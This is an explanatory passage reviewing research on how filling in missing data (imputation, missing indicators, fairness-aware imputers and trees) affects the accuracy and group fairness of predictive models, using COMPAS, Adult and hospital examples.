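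The coefficient compares individual errors, pooled across all patients, hours and measurements. It does not use patients' group membership, as an invented example with four errors shows.

| Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 0.25 |

The second row looks fairer by this measure, although group B's errors are three times as large as group A's. The coefficient also rises when a network gets easy values exactly right and does no worse on hard ones, which may be why the accurate networks scored badly.

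Muniz and colleagues also report errors by sex for six measurements, and these do not show that MRNN treats women and men more equally. For AST, a liver enzyme, MRNN's error was 0.60 for women and 0.41 for men, while SAITS's was 0.15 for women and 0.09 for men. For cholesterol, both networks' errors were about 0.5 higher for women, but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. For urine output, both networks were less accurate for men.

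### Why accurate filling need not give fair predictions

An error in a filled-in value changes a decision only if it puts the person on the wrong side of the cutoff. Suppose a lender requires an income of at least 50. If it fills in 75 for a borrower who earns 90, the error is 15, but the borrower still passes. If it fills in 48 for a borrower who earns 52, the error is only 4, but the borrower is wrongly rejected. A group with smaller errors can therefore have more wrongful rejections.

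Disparities can also exist when no data are missing. Zhang and Long trained random forests on COMPAS and added the differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates. On complete data, this total was 0.16 by sex and 0.29 by race, so even perfect imputation would not have reduced these disparities. The table shows the results when half of the values in the five columns were missing completely at random, in the training data only.

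| Method | Difference in filling error by sex | Accuracy | Total rate difference by sex | Total rate difference by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MissForest | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| MICE | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| SoftImpute | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Deletion | none filled | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

SoftImpute fills gaps by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain the whole table. Its imputation errors differed by sex as much as missForest's did, but the resulting predictions were far more equal. They were also much less accurate, so the disparity seems to be small because the model is weak. Under one of the MAR rules, several methods led to forests with almost no disparity and an accuracy of 0.46, which suggests they gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

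Predictive imputation had a clear advantage over deletion in one case. When 90% of men's values and 10% of women's were missing, deletion removed most of the men from the training data and raised the total difference by sex to 0.26. With MICE, missForest and nearest neighbours, the difference was 0.13 to 0.15, and accuracy was almost the same.

The experiment may still make deletion look better than it is. Deletion led to an accuracy of 0.70 even with 90% of the values missing in each of five columns. If those gaps had fallen independently, only one record in 100,000 would have been complete, leaving almost no data after deletion, so most of the gaps must have been in the same rows.

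### Telling the model that a value was absent

A missing value can itself be informative. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) cites evidence that people who skip questions about drinking are more likely to have an alcohol problem.

A missing indicator lets the model use this information. The developer fills the gap with zero and adds a column m that is 1 if the value was missing and 0 otherwise. In a linear model, income x then contributes

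w × x × (1 − m) + b × m

to an applicant's score. With w = 0.1 and b = 4.5, a missing income counts the same as an income of 45. Training therefore chooses the fill value b / w that best predicts the outcome, whereas mean imputation fixes it in advance.

Decision trees can handle missing values without filling them in. At each question, such as whether income is above 50, the training procedure tries sending everyone with a missing income to the "yes" side and then to the "no" side, and keeps the better option. It can also split people by whether their income is missing. Statisticians call this method "missing incorporated in attributes". The same tree can group missing incomes with high ones among homeowners and with low ones among renters.

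### What filling can cost

Feng and colleagues proved that filling in missing values before training can lower the best possible accuracy under a limit on group differences in true and false positive rates. For any α below one third, there is a dataset for which this accuracy falls by at least α, whatever the fill value, the type of model or the amount of data.

Their proof uses a single column with two categories. With α = 0.2 and the column as housing status, it works like this for 100 applicants:

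| Housing status on the form | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Owns | 40 | 0 |
| Rents | 40 | 0 |
| Blank | 20 | 20 |

A model with access to the blanks approves exactly those 20 people and makes no mistakes in either group. If the lender fills the blanks with "owns", 60 applicants appear to be owners, and 20 of them would repay. The most accurate rule is now to reject everyone, which is right for 80 applicants. Filling the blanks with "rents" has the same effect.

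The loss in this example is in accuracy. Both models treat the groups equally, since the first approves every repayer in each group and the second approves none. Accuracy would fall just as far without a fairness limit. The theorem also depends on the column having few possible values, because when there are many, a flexible model can often distinguish a filled-in average from an observed value. Adding an indicator prevents the loss, because the original data can be reconstructed from the indicator and the filled column.

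### Adapting fair training methods to gaps

Most methods for reducing disparities require complete data. Feng and colleagues proposed ways to keep information about the gaps and then apply any of these methods unchanged. Besides plain indicators, they tested three more elaborate versions:

- The weight on each column changes when another column is missing, so that a model could rely more on job history when income is blank. With 20 columns, 10 of them incomplete, this adds up to 190 columns.
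- The developer sorts records into clusters by which values are missing and trains a separate model for each. Every cluster must be large enough and contain a reasonable share of each group.
- The developer draws 10 or 20 random samples with the original mix of group and outcome, adds indicators, fills the gaps, and trains a fair model on each. Each new person gets a prediction from one of these models at random, or an average of their scores. If every model keeps the groups' error rates within some limit of each other, so does the random choice among them.

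The clearest gain was on 2,400 artificial records with two columns, one of which had missing values in a third of the records. The disadvantaged group had gaps in 43% of its records and the other group in 20%. The other column predicted the outcome in opposite directions for complete and incomplete records. Separate models for each cluster were almost perfectly accurate, with little disparity. With ordinary filling, one fair method matched that small disparity only because its predictions were no better than guesses. Adding an indicator for missing values helped less than clustering, because an indicator can raise or lower a score but cannot reverse the effect of another column.

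On two real datasets, COMPAS and an expanded version of Adult, the adapted linear models did about as well as ordinary filling under MCAR and MAR. They did better, mainly in accuracy, when the gaps were what Feng and colleagues class as MNAR. But to create those gaps in COMPAS, the researchers removed the number of prior convictions for 40% of people who were later rearrested and 10% of those who were not. If half of all defendants were rearrested, 80% of people with a missing count would have been rearrested, compared with 40% of the rest. An indicator of missingness would therefore be a strong predictor of rearrest. A court records prior convictions before anyone knows whether the defendant will be rearrested, so such a strong link between missingness and rearrest would be unusual in practice.

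The survey of US high school students is a better test because its gaps are real. With one fair method, indicators were only marginally better than filling, and letting the weights change raised accuracy but reduced fairness. With another, all three linear adaptations beat filling. The version with repeated sampling improved both accuracy and fairness with some combinations of imputation and fair method, but with others it improved accuracy and widened disparities. Feng and colleagues recommend trying several versions on held-out data, but they did not compare any of them with deletion.

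### When a gap stands in for a group

An indicator can reveal group membership to a model that has no group column. In the loan example, group B has 20% of the borrowers but half of the missing incomes, so any weight on the indicator affects borrowers in group B four times as often as those in group A.

A model with a single indicator and no group column also treats a missing income the same way for everyone. Of the 160 borrowers with missing incomes, 62.5% repaid, compared with 47.6% of the others, so the model would raise the score of anyone whose income is missing. This is unjustified for group A, where borrowers repaid equally often with or without a recorded income. In group B, 75% of those with missing incomes repaid, so the increase is too small. If the pattern came from old paperwork, as in the original example, it would not help predict whether new applicants in either group will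 repay.

The indicator can also lower a score. A person who declines to answer a question about drinking, for privacy or out of fear of discrimination, would be scored like people who declined because they drink heavily. If one group has more reason to distrust the institution asking, its members bear more of this penalty.

Applicants can also exploit the indicator. If a blank counts as an income of 45, anyone who earns less than that benefits from not answering. Feng and colleagues warn of this incentive and add that people with many missing values may receive less accurate or less stable predictions. They ask whether a system should decline to classify such people, which would require another way of serving them.

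These problems may partly explain why indicators had mixed effects in Jeanselme and colleagues' hospital simulations. An indicator is safest when the reason for a gap is known and stable, such as when a question does not apply to someone. In other cases, a developer can check whether the indicator predicts group membership and whether gaps predict the outcome equally well in each group.

### No single imputation suits every model

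Jeong and colleagues argue that developers should not separate imputation from training, because no imputation method suits every family of models. A method suits a family if at least one model in the family is accurate and has nearly equal errors between groups. The theorem behind this claim covers only different models for a single prediction task.

The proof uses two equally large groups and two columns, with the second column missing for everyone.

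| | First column | Second column | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0 | missing | 1 |
| Group 1 | 1 | missing | 0 |

One family of models predicts 1 when the second column is above a threshold. Filling that column with 1 for group 0 and 0 for group 1 allows a model in this family to be perfect. The other family predicts 1 when the first column is above a threshold, so its models ignore the filled column. They are either wrong about everyone or right about one group and wrong about the other.

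The proof as written does not show two models that need different fill values, but a small change would make it do so. If the second family instead predicted 1 when the second column is below a threshold, it would need the opposite values, 0 for group 0 and 1 for group 1. Each family would then have an imputation that works perfectly, but no imputation would work for both. The example would still be artificial, since an ordinary linear model could use the column in either direction.

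### Trees trained for fairness

Jeong and colleagues avoid imputation with a method they call Fair MIP Forest. An ordinary decision tree chooses its questions one at a time. Their method treats the whole tree as one optimization problem and chooses every question, every threshold, the side for missing values and the final predictions together, so as to minimize

share of wrong predictions + λ × disparity

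The disparity can be the difference between groups in accuracy, false positive rates or false negative rates, or the sum of the last two differences. A larger λ gives the disparity more weight. Solving the problem fully takes a long time, so the researchers trained 30 small trees on different samples of 200 or 400 records, limited training to 60 seconds per tree, and combined the trees' predictions by vote. Training all 30 trees takes about half an hour.

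Fair MIP Forest was compared with three existing fair training methods, each applied after mean or nearest-neighbour imputation. In COMPAS, where Black defendants had more missing values, Fair MIP Forest was more accurate than all three at the same difference in false negative rates. In Adult, an existing method that reweights training records did equally well after mean imputation. In the high school survey, Fair MIP Forest was more accurate when a larger difference was acceptable, but the reweighting method could reduce the difference to about 0.01, lower than Fair MIP Forest reached.

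Mean imputation followed by the right fair method was sometimes just as good, so the results do not rule out simple imputation. They support testing imputation and fair methods together, since in Adult the reweighting method worked clearly better with mean imputation, while another fair method did slightly better with nearest neighbours. The COMPAS and Adult results may also be favourable cases, because Jeong and colleagues tried different patterns of missing values and selected ones that caused large disparities. They did not test deletion.

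### Imputers that even out their errors

Other researchers keep imputation as a separate step and try to make it equally accurate for each group. Zhang and Long (2022), in *Fairness-Aware Missing Data Imputation*, added a penalty for unequal errors between groups to a neural network that fills in missing values. They also showed that errors must differ between groups by at least some amount above zero when the imputer knows the true distribution of each missing value given the recorded data. This fits their earlier COMPAS results, in which some groups' values were harder to guess under every method.

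Tadayontahmasebi, Jeong and Pedarsani (2025), in *FAIM*, trained two networks against each other. The first fills in missing values, and the second predicts each person's group from the size of the first's errors. Training penalizes the first network for errors that let the second predict confidently, which pushes the first towards similar errors for everyone. A weight sets the balance between this penalty and accuracy. Unlike group-specific mean imputation, the method needs people's groups only during training.

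The true missing values are unknown, so the training procedure measures error at each gap as the distance from the group's recorded mean. This is reasonable if gaps occur randomly within each group. But if a clinic weighs only underweight patients, the recorded mean is too low for the patients it didn't weigh, and the method evens out distances from the wrong value.

The table shows the difference between groups in average filling error when 30% of values are missing in selected columns. This error measure combines numerical and categorical columns.

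| Dataset | Mechanism | Same network without the fairness penalty | With the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | MCAR | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Folk Income, US census data | MAR | 0.038 | 0.012 or 0.017 |
| Modified law school data | MAR | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The paper gives both figures for Folk Income. The penalty reduced accuracy somewhat in Adult, mostly in categorical columns, and very little in Folk Income.

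Tadayontahmasebi and colleagues then tested whether filling gaps more equally across groups leads to fairer predictions. They cite Nezami and colleagues (2024), who found that imputing training data, rather than deleting incomplete records, made predictions of college students' success more accurate but often less fair to Black and Hispanic students. They therefore trained models on complete records and filled gaps only in the test data. In the law school data, the difference in accuracy between white and other applicants fell from about 0.17 to 0.09, while the F1 score fell from about 0.82 to 0.79. Group-specific mean imputation also did well in this test.

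The researchers altered the test scores in the law school data to make the groups differ more. They also generated the outcome from the three columns in which they later created gaps, so errors in filling those columns were bound to affect the predictions. Their supporting theorem assumes a model that makes almost no mistakes on complete data, so nearly all its errors come from filling. Models used in lending or to predict rearrest are much less accurate, and in the larger experiments of Arif Khan and colleagues, filling gaps equally accurately across groups did not reliably lead to equal predictions.

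*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) deals with relevant columns that are missing entirely from the data or that may be unfair to use, rather than with gaps in recorded columns.
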